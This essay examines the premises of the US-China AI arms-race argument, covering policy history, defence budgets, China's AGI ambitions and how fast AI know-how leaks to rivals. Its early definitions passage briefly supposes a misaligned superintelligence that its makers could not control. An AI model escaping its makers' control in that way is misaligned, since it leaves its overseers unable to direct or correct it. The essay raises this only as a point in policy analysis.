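# The arms-race argument for AI development: whether it holds and what values it assumes

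## The argument and its premises

The arms-race argument is that if the United States does not build the most powerful AI as fast as it can, China will build it first, and the world will be worse off. American officials, company heads and policy researchers have made some version of this argument since about 2017, and they have used it to support limits on chip sales, larger military budgets and the repeal of safety rules. A Chinese official could make the same argument with the two countries reversed.

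Rivalry alone does not get anyone to "as fast as possible". That conclusion takes five premises:

1. The rival seeks the same goal. China is trying to build the same kind of AI and would get there if the United States slowed down.
2. Being first brings lasting power, so whoever comes second cannot simply catch up a year later.
3. Speed risks less than losing. Hurried development may cause accidents or worse, but a rival's victory would be worse still.
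4. Our side's AI would have or serve better values than the rival's.
5. No agreement can replace the race, because the rival would refuse one or cheat on it, or because nobody could check.

People who make the argument rarely state all five premises, and the conclusion depends on each in a different way. There is no one to race against if the rival wants something else, and if a lead brings no lasting power, whoever comes second loses only some sales or some years. The premise about speed is a comparison, so it depends on how bad losing would be, and that depends on how long the winner's power lasts and what the winner does with it.

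A government could drop the values premise and still want to win out of self-interest. Without the premise, though, it could give people in Brazil or Kenya no reason to hope that it wins. The premise turns a national interest into a claim about what is good for everybody, which is probably why so many versions of the argument include it.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. Many proponents of the arms-race argument expect superintelligence to follow soon after AGI, since AGI could do AI research and so speed up work on its own successors. The first state to develop superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals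 its makers intend. It complicates the argument because the makers of a misaligned superintelligence would not control it, so it would matter little which country they lived in.

In international relations, a security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes for its own safety alarm another, which responds in kind, leaving both less safe. The political scientist Robert Jervis set out the idea in 1978, and Paul Scharre tries to apply it to military AI in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). People who accept the arms-race argument treat a rival's build-up as a reason to hurry, but in a security dilemma some of that build-up may be a response to their own side's.

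### From China's 2017 plan to "Winning the Race"

An early and prominent use of the phrase "AI arms race" came in a 2015 open letter warning against autonomous weapons. The AI and robotics researchers who signed it said the key question for humanity was whether to start such a race or prevent it. Within a few years, people who wanted more spending on AI were using the phrase too.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article critical of the race story, traces American fears of losing back to 2017. That year China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030, which is a different goal from building superintelligence. In a presidential debate in December 2019, the Democratic candidate Andrew Yang said the United States was "potentially losing the AI arms race to China right now" (Foreign Policy, 2019).

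In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, called for a five-fold rise in Pentagon AI spending and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans," the commissioners wrote. Part of their values premise was that Russia and China were likely to field military AI with less rigorous testing than American systems get. One can hold the values premise without wanting a race. Scharre rejects the phrase "arms race" but calls it "undoubtedly true" that Russia and China care less than the United States about ethics, safety and international law.

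The Biden administration turned the argument into trade policy in October 2022 by broadly restricting sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. OpenAI released ChatGPT the next month. According to Transformer, three ideas then became popular in Washington policy circles: AGI was near, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. If all three are true, keeping chips out of China looks like the most important thing a government can do.

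Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published one of the most widely read versions of this argument in June 2024, in a long essay called *Situational Awareness*. The *Summary of Situational Awareness* on the Effective Altruism Forum sets out the steps. AGI speeds up AI research so much that vastly superhuman systems follow about a year later. Those systems speed up every field of science and technology, which gives their owner a decisive military advantage. Aligning them is difficult but probably doable. China is still in the race, and if it gets there first, the result may be a stable, global totalitarian regime. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner expresses the values premise through his names for the two sides. He writes that in the race to AGI "the free world's very survival will be at stake", and he calls the opponents "the authoritarian powers".

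Aschenbrenner did not think speed was enough. Axios (2024), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, quoted his forecast that American labs would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months because they had not protected their research well enough. If a rival can steal the finished model, careful safety work in the United States protects nobody. He proposed a national defence project with far better security and a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy.

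Two heads of AI companies made the arms-race argument in 2024. In a July op-ed for the Washington Post, Sam Altman of OpenAI presented a choice between an AI future led by the United States and its allies and an authoritarian one. In October Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who by 2026 was calling for the industry to slow down, described an "entente" strategy in "Machines of Loving Grace", crediting it to a draft from the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute. A group of allied countries would scale up AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to the chips it needs. They would then offer authoritarian states a share of the economic benefits if they became liberal democracies. Those that refused would face a superior AI-equipped military. The physicist Max Tegmark writes in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that others privately call the same strategy "hegemony" or "crush China".

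Amodei has attached a condition to his values premise at least since his later essay "The Adolescence of Technology". According to The Decoder's summary, the essay's central demand is that democracies use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries. Amodei thus in effect grants that democracies might lose their better values in the course of winning the race.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. Eight months later the White House published its AI Action Plan under the title "Winning the Race". *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes the plan's opening, "The United States is in a race to achieve global dominance". According to the plan, the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic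 and military benefits. Those sentences say little about values. Vice President JD Vance raised them when he worried that, after a pause for safety, Americans might "find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." OpenAI also raised them in its comments to the government on the plan, where it hoped that "American-led AI built on democratic principles" would prevail over "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI".

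These statements mix two claims. OpenAI's phrase suggests that a model from a democracy will behave better. Aschenbrenner's fear is about the government that controls the system, and it would apply even if Chinese and American models were identical. Evidence that a Chinese chatbot censors its answers supports the claim about models, but does little to show what either government would do with a superintelligence.

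Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth stated the premise about speed most bluntly in an order to integrate AI into various military systems, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

### Three races under one name

Hegseth was talking about weapons, Aschenbrenner was talking about superintelligence, and the Action Plan is largely about markets. All three use the word "race", but victory would look quite different in each case.

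Winning the race for superintelligence means getting there first and turning the lead into a decisive strategic advantage. How the winner would then keep that lead is often left vague. Arbel and Tokson expect AI capabilities to spread even faster than past weapons did, so they think a permanent win would require conquering the rival, destroying its ability to do AI research and monitoring it continually, or threatening annihilation credibly enough to force lasting submission. A proponent might answer that an overwhelming lead would permit gentler methods. Amodei's offer of shared benefits is an attempt at this, although it is backed by military force.

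In military AI, the race is to field the technology. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that the country that integrates new technology into war-fighting most rapidly and effectively wins. Hegseth has likewise said that "speed wins". This race has no finish line, because a lead lasts only until the other side fields something comparable. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre called it an "adoption competition", a contest over which military's organisational culture can put the technology to use.

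Winning can also mean gaining world market share. David Sacks, as White House AI adviser, said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". James Lewis, a technology policy scholar writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, also considers company revenue and market share the most reliable measures of success. This version of the race doesn't require a belief in superintelligence. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

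People who say they are beating China can support opposite policies. Those who fear a Chinese superintelligence want to keep advanced chips out of China, while those who want the world on American technology want to sell them. Sacks has argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have an incentive to make its own, and the chipmaker Nvidia says that America "wins" by "sharing our technologies with the world".

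The stakes do not carry over either. A government might reasonably run some risk of catastrophe to prevent permanent rule by a dictatorship. It is much harder to justify that risk for a larger share of the software market, which a country can lose in one decade and win back in the next. So when a speaker takes the stakes from superintelligence and the evidence of a close contest from sales figures, the premises belong to different arguments and support neither conclusion. The Action Plan comes close to this mistake when it likens the AI race to the space race. The space race ended with the Moon landing, and Arbel and Tokson object that AI has no comparable endpoint.

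### Whether it is an arms race

"Arms race" also has a technical meaning. Lewis traces the idea from the late nineteenth century, when Britain and its European rivals competed to build warships, through German rearmament in the 1930s to the nuclear build-up of the Cold War. Scharre uses a definition from the political scientist Michael Wallace, who in 1979 described "simultaneous abnormal rates of growth in the military outlays of two or more nations". Under this definition, the growth must come from the rivalry rather than domestic causes, and the states must have roughly comparable capabilities and closely linked foreign and defence policies. Wallace put normal growth in defence spending at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation. In an arms race it exceeds 10 percent and may reach 20 or 25. Other scholars set different thresholds or none, but most definitions include rapid growth.

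Scharre thought that the United States and China arguably met the conditions about comparable, entangled rivals but failed the one about spending. One estimate put American defence spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, or 0.7 percent of the Pentagon's budget. That spending would have to grow about fifteen-fold to raise the whole budget by 10 percent. He later gave Rodriguez a figure of roughly 1 percent, which is still too small to meet the condition.

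In April 2026 the Pentagon asked for growth on about that scale. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists $102.5 billion for autonomy and AI, including $53.6 billion for drones and defences against them and $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure.

| US military spending on AI | Amount | Share of defence total |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development, fiscal 2020 (Scharre) | $5 billion | 0.7% |
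| Request for fiscal 2027, AI lines without drones (Department of War) | $48.9 billion | 3.4% |
| Request for fiscal 2027, AI and drones together (Department of War) | $102.5 billion | 7.1% |

The rows are not strictly comparable. The 2020 figure leaves out procurement. The drone money includes leased logistics sites and interceptors, which are not AI in the ordinary sense, and both large sums cover several years. The budget also has AI spending elsewhere. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control, including the $46 billion. A fair estimate seems to be 3 to 7 percent, compared with less than 1 percent in 2020.

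Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports that the whole request, about $1,450 billion, was 42 percent above the current year's budget. That implies a current budget of roughly $1,020 billion, so the AI and drone lines equal about 10 percent of it. Most of the drone money would go through one little-known office, the Defense Autonomous Working Group, whose funding would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion. If Congress had agreed to the request, the American half of Wallace's condition would easily be met, and AI would be a substantial part of the reason.

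Congress has not agreed to the $54.6 billion request. Only $1 billion of it was in the base budget, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). The rest depended on a $350 billion package that the administration hoped to pass by reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026) reported in October that the House had proposed $60 billion instead, largely for munitions and the cost of active conflicts. After the November midterm elections, McDougall (2026) judged in *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown* that a reconciliation bill was probably no longer an option, while the presumed next chair of the House Armed Services Committee talked of capping defence spending at $1 trillion. By early December the package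 had apparently hit a dead end, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*.

Senators have tried to save part of it. Their regular spending bill includes $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, including $3 billion in extra money for the working group, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Without the $350 billion package, the administration's request falls to $1.1 trillion, about 8 percent above the current year before inflation. After inflation, the increase is closer to Wallace's normal range than to what he counts as an arms race. A $1 trillion cap would mean no growth. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* calls its recommendation the largest annual discretionary investment in defence in American history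 in real terms, but puts it at 3.22 percent of national income, well below the Cold War average.

Wallace's definition also requires abnormal growth on both sides at once. China's official defence budget rose 7 percent in 2026, after 7.2 percent in each of the three years before, and RTHK's *China's defence budget growth slows to 7pc* (2026) reports eleven straight years of single-digit growth. Arab News' *China raises defense budget by 7 percent for 2026* (2026) puts the budget at $276.8 billion, about a third of the American one. The official figures omit some spending. CSIS's *Making Sense of China's Government Budget* cites estimates that actual spending is 30 to 40 percent higher, and one study, adjusted for purchasing power, that puts it at about double the official figure. But Wallace measures growth, and hidden spending raises the total without necessarily changing how fast it grows.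 On the official figures, China's spending is rising steadily, but China is not in an arms race in his sense.

It is less clear whether the condition about causes is met, because nobody knows how much of the planned growth comes from rivalry with China in particular. The Pentagon justified its request partly by the need to stay ahead of adversaries. But it also cited decades of neglect in the defence industry and lessons from recent wars, and asked for $29.9 billion to repair barracks and other buildings.

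Even with better budget data, AI would fit the arms-race model poorly because it is a general-purpose technology, one with uses across most of an economy. Scharre compares it to electricity and the internal combustion engine. Analysts cannot count AI systems the way they could count battleships in 1910, because the same model may check invoices for one customer and sort satellite images for another. Most investment in AI is private, and adding it to military spending would make the total far larger but the military share far smaller. Lewis points out that nobody spoke of an "internet arms race" 25 years ago, though the internet changed a great deal.

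This point weakens the proponents' case less than it may seem, because a technology can help some countries rule others without being a weapon. Scharre himself gives the example of industrialization. In 1790 China held roughly a third of world manufacturing and Europe about a quarter. By 1900 Europe had 62 percent and China 6, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 percent of the world's land. This history is a good reason to care about falling behind in AI but a weaker reason to hurry whatever the consequences, since the shift took more than a century and the gains went to countries that adopted industrial technology widely.

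Aschenbrenner would argue that superintelligence compresses a century of change into a few years. Lewis denies that having advanced AI guarantees a strategic advantage. They disagree about whether being first brings lasting power, and no definition of "arms race" can settle that.

Scharre himself proposes the term "security dilemma." He worries most that if one military lets machines decide faster than humans can in battle, the other may feel forced to do the same, and both will lose some control over the war. This is a better description, but it does not refute the arms-race argument. Scharre cites Charles Glaser, a scholar of international relations, who argues that arming can be rational even when the rival will arm in response. The term does draw attention to the rival's reaction, a drawback of arming that talk of a race tends to leave out. Arbel and Tokson think such talk itself produces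 the reaction, because each government takes the other's investment as proof that the race is real. In 2021, Scharre similarly advised governments to stop claiming that there is an AI arms race, since such claims may tempt other states to skimp on testing.

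## Whether China is racing towards the same goal

Premise 1 claims both that China is trying to build the same kind of AI as the United States and that China would succeed if the United States slowed down. American officials tend to treat both claims as settled. In clips that Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) played in June, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China second and "trailing substantially". Neither official mentioned in the clips what China is trying to build.

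Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who works on AI risk and governance, disputes the claim that China is racing the United States to superintelligence and hopes to turn it into lasting dominance. In "The Most Dangerous Fiction", a chapter in a 2026 Springer volume, he calls this story "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his conclusion.

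### What Ó hÉigeartaigh denies

That sentence is about who tells the story. Americans could be the only people saying that China is racing and still be right, so the argument depends on what he says about China itself. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier version of the chapter, where he writes that "a race needs at least two competitors trying to win". He adds that the existing race to AGI is mostly between American companies. In 2025, he and the independent researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China that China "is not presently racing towards AGI".

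The word "presently" leaves open that China could build AGI, or try to, later. He and Loke think competition between the two countries over AI is inevitable for now. He also finds it plausible that AI will at some point let whoever leads keep the lead indefinitely, which is most of what proponents of the arms-race argument believe about superintelligence. But he denies that China is now trying to reach superintelligence first in order to dominate. His claim would still hold if the Chinese government merely wanted to sell more AI than the Americans or put it in drones.

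The sources for this view overlap a good deal. Transformer based much of its article on a paper that the article's author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Rendall and colleagues also rely on Ó hÉigeartaigh. So it is useful that specialists on Chinese technology have reached similar conclusions. In High Capacity's *Does China care about AGI?* (2026), Kyle Chan writes that Chinese tech leaders talk openly about AGI but that policymakers don't seem focused on a race to it.

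ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, from April 2025, is probably the fairest treatment of this question. It stages a debate between a Believer, who thinks China is racing to beat the United States to AGI, and a Skeptic, who doubts it. The newsletter judged that the Skeptic won, especially on government policy, but warned that its verdict applied only to early 2025.

### What the official plans ask for

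China's most comprehensive national plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. Like the 2015 Internet+ initiative, it aims to spread a technology across industries, most urgently to boost the economy and cope with demographic problems. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment describes the Communist Party's view of AI as "very instrumental" because its leaders ask what AI can do for their economic, political and social goals five years from now.

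Under its 15th Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer reads this phrase as a sign that the government has not committed itself to any approach. That seems right, since a government in a hurry would presumably set a target or a date. But the phrase is at least some evidence against the claim that Chinese leaders have no interest in general AI.

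An earlier official mention came in spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, when the Politburo stressed developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the standard Chinese term for AGI. A more direct translation is "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which could mean a system that matches humans at everything or just one that can do several jobs. ChinaTalk's Believer points out that everyone was talking about human-level AI that spring. The Skeptic replies that Chinese state media usually clarify big announcements afterwards, and that an op-ed in the *People's Daily* did so a couple of months later. Its author contrasted general-purpose with specialised AI and said the general-purpose kind was still in its "early stages".

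Funding decisions are better evidence of China's goals than vocabulary, because officials had to decide what the Politburo wanted them to fund. The industry ministry made AGI a focus of a new funding round, alongside humanoid robots, brain-computer interfaces and the metaverse. Its AGI projects were to set up data centres with 1,024 graphics chips each by 2025, when American companies were building clusters of 100,000. Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong also announced AGI initiatives, but according to the Skeptic, the details mostly concerned healthcare, government services and self-driving cars.

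The term "AGI" has since also become a business buzzword in China. Qian's *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai whose guests joke that the place is "all about bubbles". ByteDance and other technology companies sent flowers when it opened. An American analyst who counted mentions of AGI in Chinese sources would overestimate how many people there expect superintelligence.

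Some prominent Chinese scientists also doubt the dominant view in Silicon Valley that training ever larger language models on ever more chips will lead to AGI. One of them is Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. He and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, argue that true AGI must be embodied so that it can interact with the physical world. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke in The Wire China, most of the government's influential advisers consider current methods a promising but probably inadequate step towards AGI.

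This is decent evidence that China is not rushing towards general AI, but weaker evidence that it has a different goal. Zhu runs an institute for general AI, and if embodiment is the way to achieve it, putting AI into factories, hospitals and cars might be part of the work. *Wuhan's AI Development*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, takes roughly this view. It describes how Wuhan's practice of exposing AI to real-world challenges supports China's "march to general AI". So the Skeptic may be assuming too much in joking that AI+ means AI plus "literally anything but AGI", because a planner who believed Zhu could write the same document as one who cared only about productivity.

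### Money and chips

A state that expected superintelligence within a few years, and thought it would decide who rules the world, would presumably gather its chips in one place and spend as much as it needed to. In April 2025, ChinaTalk compared US and Chinese spending.

| Spender and purpose | Amount | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, cloud and AI hardware | $52.4 billion over three years | $17.5 billion |
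| Bank of China, support for the whole AI industry | $140 billion over five years | $28 billion |
| Google, 2024 | | $52.6 billion |
| Microsoft, 2024 | | $75.6 billion |
| Amazon, 2024 | | $77.8 billion |
| Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project (intended) | | $100 billion |

Alibaba's plan was the largest investment a private Chinese company had made in AI infrastructure, and it exceeded Alibaba's total capital spending over the previous ten years. The yearly amount was still only a third of what Google spent in 2024. The Bank of China's money was meant for robots, new materials and biomanufacturing as well as large models.

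More recent figures don't suggest that the gap has closed. The Guardian (2026) reported in January that China was investing $100 billion in AI infrastructure, with government policy focused on practical applications. In May, Chan told Transformer that American companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars in new data centres to create AGI, while Chinese developers competed on efficiency, adoption and physical integration. Zhipu, one of the leading Chinese AI companies, had raised about $2 billion from its funding rounds and stock-market listing combined, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

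It isn't clear how much these sums reveal about China's intentions, since a country can be racing even if it is short of money. The founder of DeepSeek has complained that Chinese investors want quick returns, so at least some of the gap reflects money that Chinese companies wanted and couldn't get. Lack of money explains less of the government's behavior. It raised $47 billion for the third round of its semiconductor fund, and could presumably have raised a similar amount for one enormous AI project if its leaders had thought the project would decide which country dominated the century.

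There is a similar dispute about chips. Transformer reports no concerted move by the Chinese government to centralise computing power. ChinaTalk's Believer blames American export controls, arguing that China would build giant clusters if it could buy the parts. The Skeptic answers that China added an estimated one million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but that their owners scattered them across small sites and left many underused. This is a good reply, although it doesn't account for the chips' quality. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* still describes computing power as a real constraint on Chinese companies, though one with real workarounds. While the export controls remain, it is hard for either side to test its claims about what China would build without them.

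According to DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford discussion of the Five-Year Plan, the plan reasserts central authority over where data centres go because local governments had built them without regard for power supply or demand. This policy is meant to reduce waste and is not a national AI project, though it could make one easier to organise later.

The lack of a Chinese Manhattan Project is also weaker evidence against a race than critics sometimes imply, because the American government has not pooled the nation's chips either; private companies built the large American clusters. Rendall and colleagues note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, so even the United States has not consistently behaved like a government in a race. Neither country is racing if only state-run projects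 count, and if company projects count too, the answer for China depends on what its companies want.

### The evidence of ambition

The Chinese companies say plainly that they want AGI. ChinaTalk quotes Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek as saying, "Our destination is AGI." Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, speaks of research on superintelligence and an "aim to lead the world". Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, has called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Tang and Yang both spoke at AGI-Next, a Beijing summit in January 2026, along with senior researchers from Alibaba and Tencent, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*.

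Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, has given a commercial reason for pursuing AGI. He said it could perform more than 80 percent of human capabilities and, since wages make up half of the world's output, achieving it would create the world's largest industry. Sam Altman could have made the same argument, and it does not mention China ruling anyone. But Wu's motives may not matter much to someone who fears a Chinese superintelligence, because they fear what the Communist Party could do with it once it existed.

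Robin Li of Baidu disagrees, saying that today's best AI is far from AGI and that nobody knows how to get there. But several of the strongest Chinese labs are trying to build what OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to build, and anyone who claims that "China isn't racing" has to account for them.

Evidence about the government is more mixed. The 2017 plan for world leadership in AI was openly competitive. Ó hÉigeartaigh's slides *AGI* (2019) quoted its aim "to build China's first-mover advantage" in the technology. Xi Jinping said in 2018 that AI would profoundly affect the international political and economic landscape. In February 2025 Gao Wen, a laboratory head who had once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in the *People's Daily* that the field was moving from "weak AI to strong AI" and called AI the "strategic commanding height in great power competition". The Skeptic responds to the older statements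 that the government was then buying facial recognition, surveillance and industrial automation. Its much-advertised AI "megaproject" came to $300 million, divided among dozens of small research projects. Gao's article is harder to dismiss, though he was one adviser writing an op-ed.

DeepSeek's success in early 2025 might have changed the government's mind. Within weeks, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had met Premier Li Qiang and Xi. The Believer counts this as state backing for a company whose stated aim is AGI, while the Skeptic notes that hardware makers such as Huawei and BYD got the best seats at the meeting with Xi. The government's annual work report afterwards promoted AI+, large-model applications and AI-enabled phones, but included nothing like an ambitious national project built around DeepSeek.

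Chinese military programmes are relevant to a different version of the premise, in which the race is for weapons. ChinaTalk's Skeptic accepts that military concerns could justify the spending on chips. In this version, it hardly matters whether Chinese generals believe in superintelligence, since targeting software and drone swarms don't require it. But an army's interest in drones is not evidence that its government is trying to build superintelligence.

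### Signs of change since 2025

In October 2025, NBC News reported that China was "starting to talk about AI superintelligence" and that some Americans had noticed. A year later, Rendall and colleagues cite the report as a contrary source but still conclude that China is not obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They also see less secrecy and fewer technology controls than during the nuclear arms race.

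ChinaTalk had said it would change its verdict if the government or major investors started "radically centralizing resources" while their public statements changed in tone. In July 2026 Xi gave what ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* calls his biggest speech on AI yet. According to the Asia Society, he again stressed open source and AI as a public good, and he presented a new international AI organisation with headquarters in Shanghai and 29 founding members. This seems an unlikely message from a leader preparing his country to sprint towards a decisive weapon.

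Chinese companies let anyone, including American competitors and the Pentagon, download and run many of their best models. A government would be unlikely to allow this if it thought the next version might give its owner control of the world. The policy therefore suggests that Chinese leaders don't expect superintelligence from the next few releases, though they may not dismiss the idea altogether, since there are also commercial reasons to publish models.

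A Chinese decision to stop publishing its AI models would deserve more attention than another speech. The Asia Society mentions public reports in 2026 that Beijing was considering export restrictions on advanced Chinese models, although the heads of the labs said they had felt no government pressure to close them. ChinaTalk's contributors discussed scenarios ranging from leaving the companies alone to nationalising them. Amadori and colleagues note an earlier Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they might divulge secrets. All this is consistent with a government that increasingly regards AI as a strategic asset, but it would also be consistent with the early stages of a race, and outsiders would have difficulty telling the two apart for a while.

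### A rival that races and a rival that could

All of this evidence is public, and a government could hide an AGI programme. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said that China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition", but one would expect him to say that whether or not China was racing. Published plans are still informative, because China's central government uses them to tell ministries, provinces and banks what to do. The officials who funded clusters of 1,024 chips believed they were following such instructions. A secret programme would have to get its chips and engineers without those channels, in a country short of advanced chips. Such a programme is possible, but it would probably be much smaller than what American companies are doing openly.

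China is more likely to start racing later than to be racing in secret now. Aschenbrenner, the best-known advocate of racing, based his argument in Situational Awareness on a later start. Amadori and colleagues quote his warning about what would follow "if and when the CCP mobilizes in the race to AGI", so in 2024 he assumed that the Chinese state had not yet mobilised. He and Ó hÉigeartaigh disagree less about what China was doing than about what it would do next. Rendall and colleagues add that China might feel compelled to race if the idea of a race becomes widely accepted, so American policy could affect whether China races.

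Proponents can therefore make a better argument by claiming only that China could catch up, rather than that it is already racing. Chinese companies already have the ambition and the engineers, and according to a January 2026 article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, they are probably well placed to follow closely if American labs reach superintelligence. Xi could decide at short notice to give Chinese companies the country's chips. Beliefs about how soon AGI will come can also change quickly. Allen Zhu, a Chinese venture capitalist who had called AGI's advocates delusional, said about a year later that DeepSeek was "almost making me believe in AGI".

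But a rival that could catch up does not justify the same policy as one that is already racing. Suppose Chinese labs are nine months behind and learn mostly from American work. If the American labs stop for six months to fix a safety problem, they are still ahead when they start again. If they stop for two years, the Chinese labs catch up after about nine months and then have to make further progress on their own, with less money and fewer chips. They might well do it. Only a pause long enough for the Chinese labs to catch up would be a gamble on whether China wants superintelligence enough to build it without an American example to follow.

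So the weaker premise supports staying somewhat ahead, protecting the most advanced models from theft, and watching for signs that China is pooling its chips or closing its models. It does not by itself support going as fast as possible, because an American government could wait to speed up until those signs appeared. Aschenbrenner would say that this is too late. He thinks that once AI systems do the research, a lead of months could be decisive, and a government that waited for proof of a Chinese mobilisation might spend those months interpreting the evidence.

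## How much a lead in AI is worth

Aschenbrenner's fear of wasting a few months makes sense only if a lead of a few months can make a lasting difference. In most industries it can't, because competitors soon catch up. Under premise 2, AI is an exception because being first brings lasting power.

### From a small lead to dominance

The argument that a lead in AI would give a country a decisive strategic advantage starts with AI systems doing AI research. A lab could run many thousands of copies day and night, and a country that was a few months ahead when this began would extend its lead every week. It would then use its systems to improve its weapons, factories and hacking until its rival could not counter its military or economic power. It would use that power to stop the rival from ever catching up.

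AI might speed up research less than this suggests, because researchers also have to test their ideas by training models, which takes chips. A million artificial researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips.

AI might also fail to speed up its own development. Arbel and Tokson point out that diminishing returns are normal in technology. The scaling laws, which describe how models improve as developers add computing power and data, are log-linear, so each equal improvement requires multiplying the resources. Arbel and Tokson expect hardware, industrial capacity and electricity to be the real limits, and China may have the advantage in some of these. This is a fair reason for doubt, but scaling laws describe how much extra computing power improves models when the methods stay much the same, and the point of having AI do research would be to find better methods.

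Turning inventions into power also takes time. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a RAND collection, the political scientist James Fearon imagines an AGI with brilliant ideas for making drone swarms work. Somebody still has to build the factories, and the military then has to make thousands of decisions about using the drones, among people and departments with different goals. Fearon suspects that the biggest military gains will go to whoever uses AGI to make their defence industry radically more efficient, which he considers mostly a problem of politics and organisation.

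The leader would also have to use its power before it faded, and a democratic government might well refuse to use it in the violent ways that Arbel and Tokson describe. If each of these four steps had a 70 percent chance of happening, given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be 24 percent. At that probability, winning would not normally lead to dominance, but the possibility would still be large enough to take seriously.

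### How know-how spreads

If AI has no finish line, as Arbel and Tokson argue, any lead is temporary. ChinaTalk's *AI Race* argues that the lack of an endpoint is no reason to relax, because even very short-term differences in capability could have long-term consequences. In an example from Fearon that fits this, Azerbaijan's early adoption of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. Armenia can buy drones too, but that does not give it the territory back.

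A temporary lead can matter, and it matters more the longer it lasts. How long it lasts depends largely on leakage, the spread of AI know-how to rivals. Arbel and Tokson think leakage is so severe that racing ahead often helps competitors advance too.

Their main example is o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Researchers had long speculated that this approach would give models new abilities, but nobody outside OpenAI knew whether it worked at scale. OpenAI released a preview in September 2024 and said little about its methods, but competitors learned from the release alone that the approach worked, and they redirected their efforts towards it. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download.

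*How far behind are open models?* reports that DeepSeek's R1 took 4.3 months to catch up with OpenAI's September model. The WeirdML benchmark team measured this by when each model passed the same threshold on a test. By January, however, OpenAI was already selling the full o1, released in December, which R1 had not matched. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single Capabilities Index. R1 scores 139 on it, compared with 137 for o1-mini, also from September, and 143 for the full o1.

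It is also unclear how much of this was imitation. DeepSeek may have been working on reasoning models before September, in which case the four months show how far behind it was, not how fast it copied. Either way, the short gap gives a lab less reason to expect that it can keep a breakthrough to itself for years.

Other leaks are easier to trace. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. DeepSeek built smaller versions of R1 on Meta's Llama models, and Meta reportedly set up teams to reverse-engineer DeepSeek's techniques. Companies can also train one model on the outputs of another, which is called distillation. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's report that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's own count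 shows that the three companies thought Claude's answers were worth a lot of trouble, but not how much their models improved.

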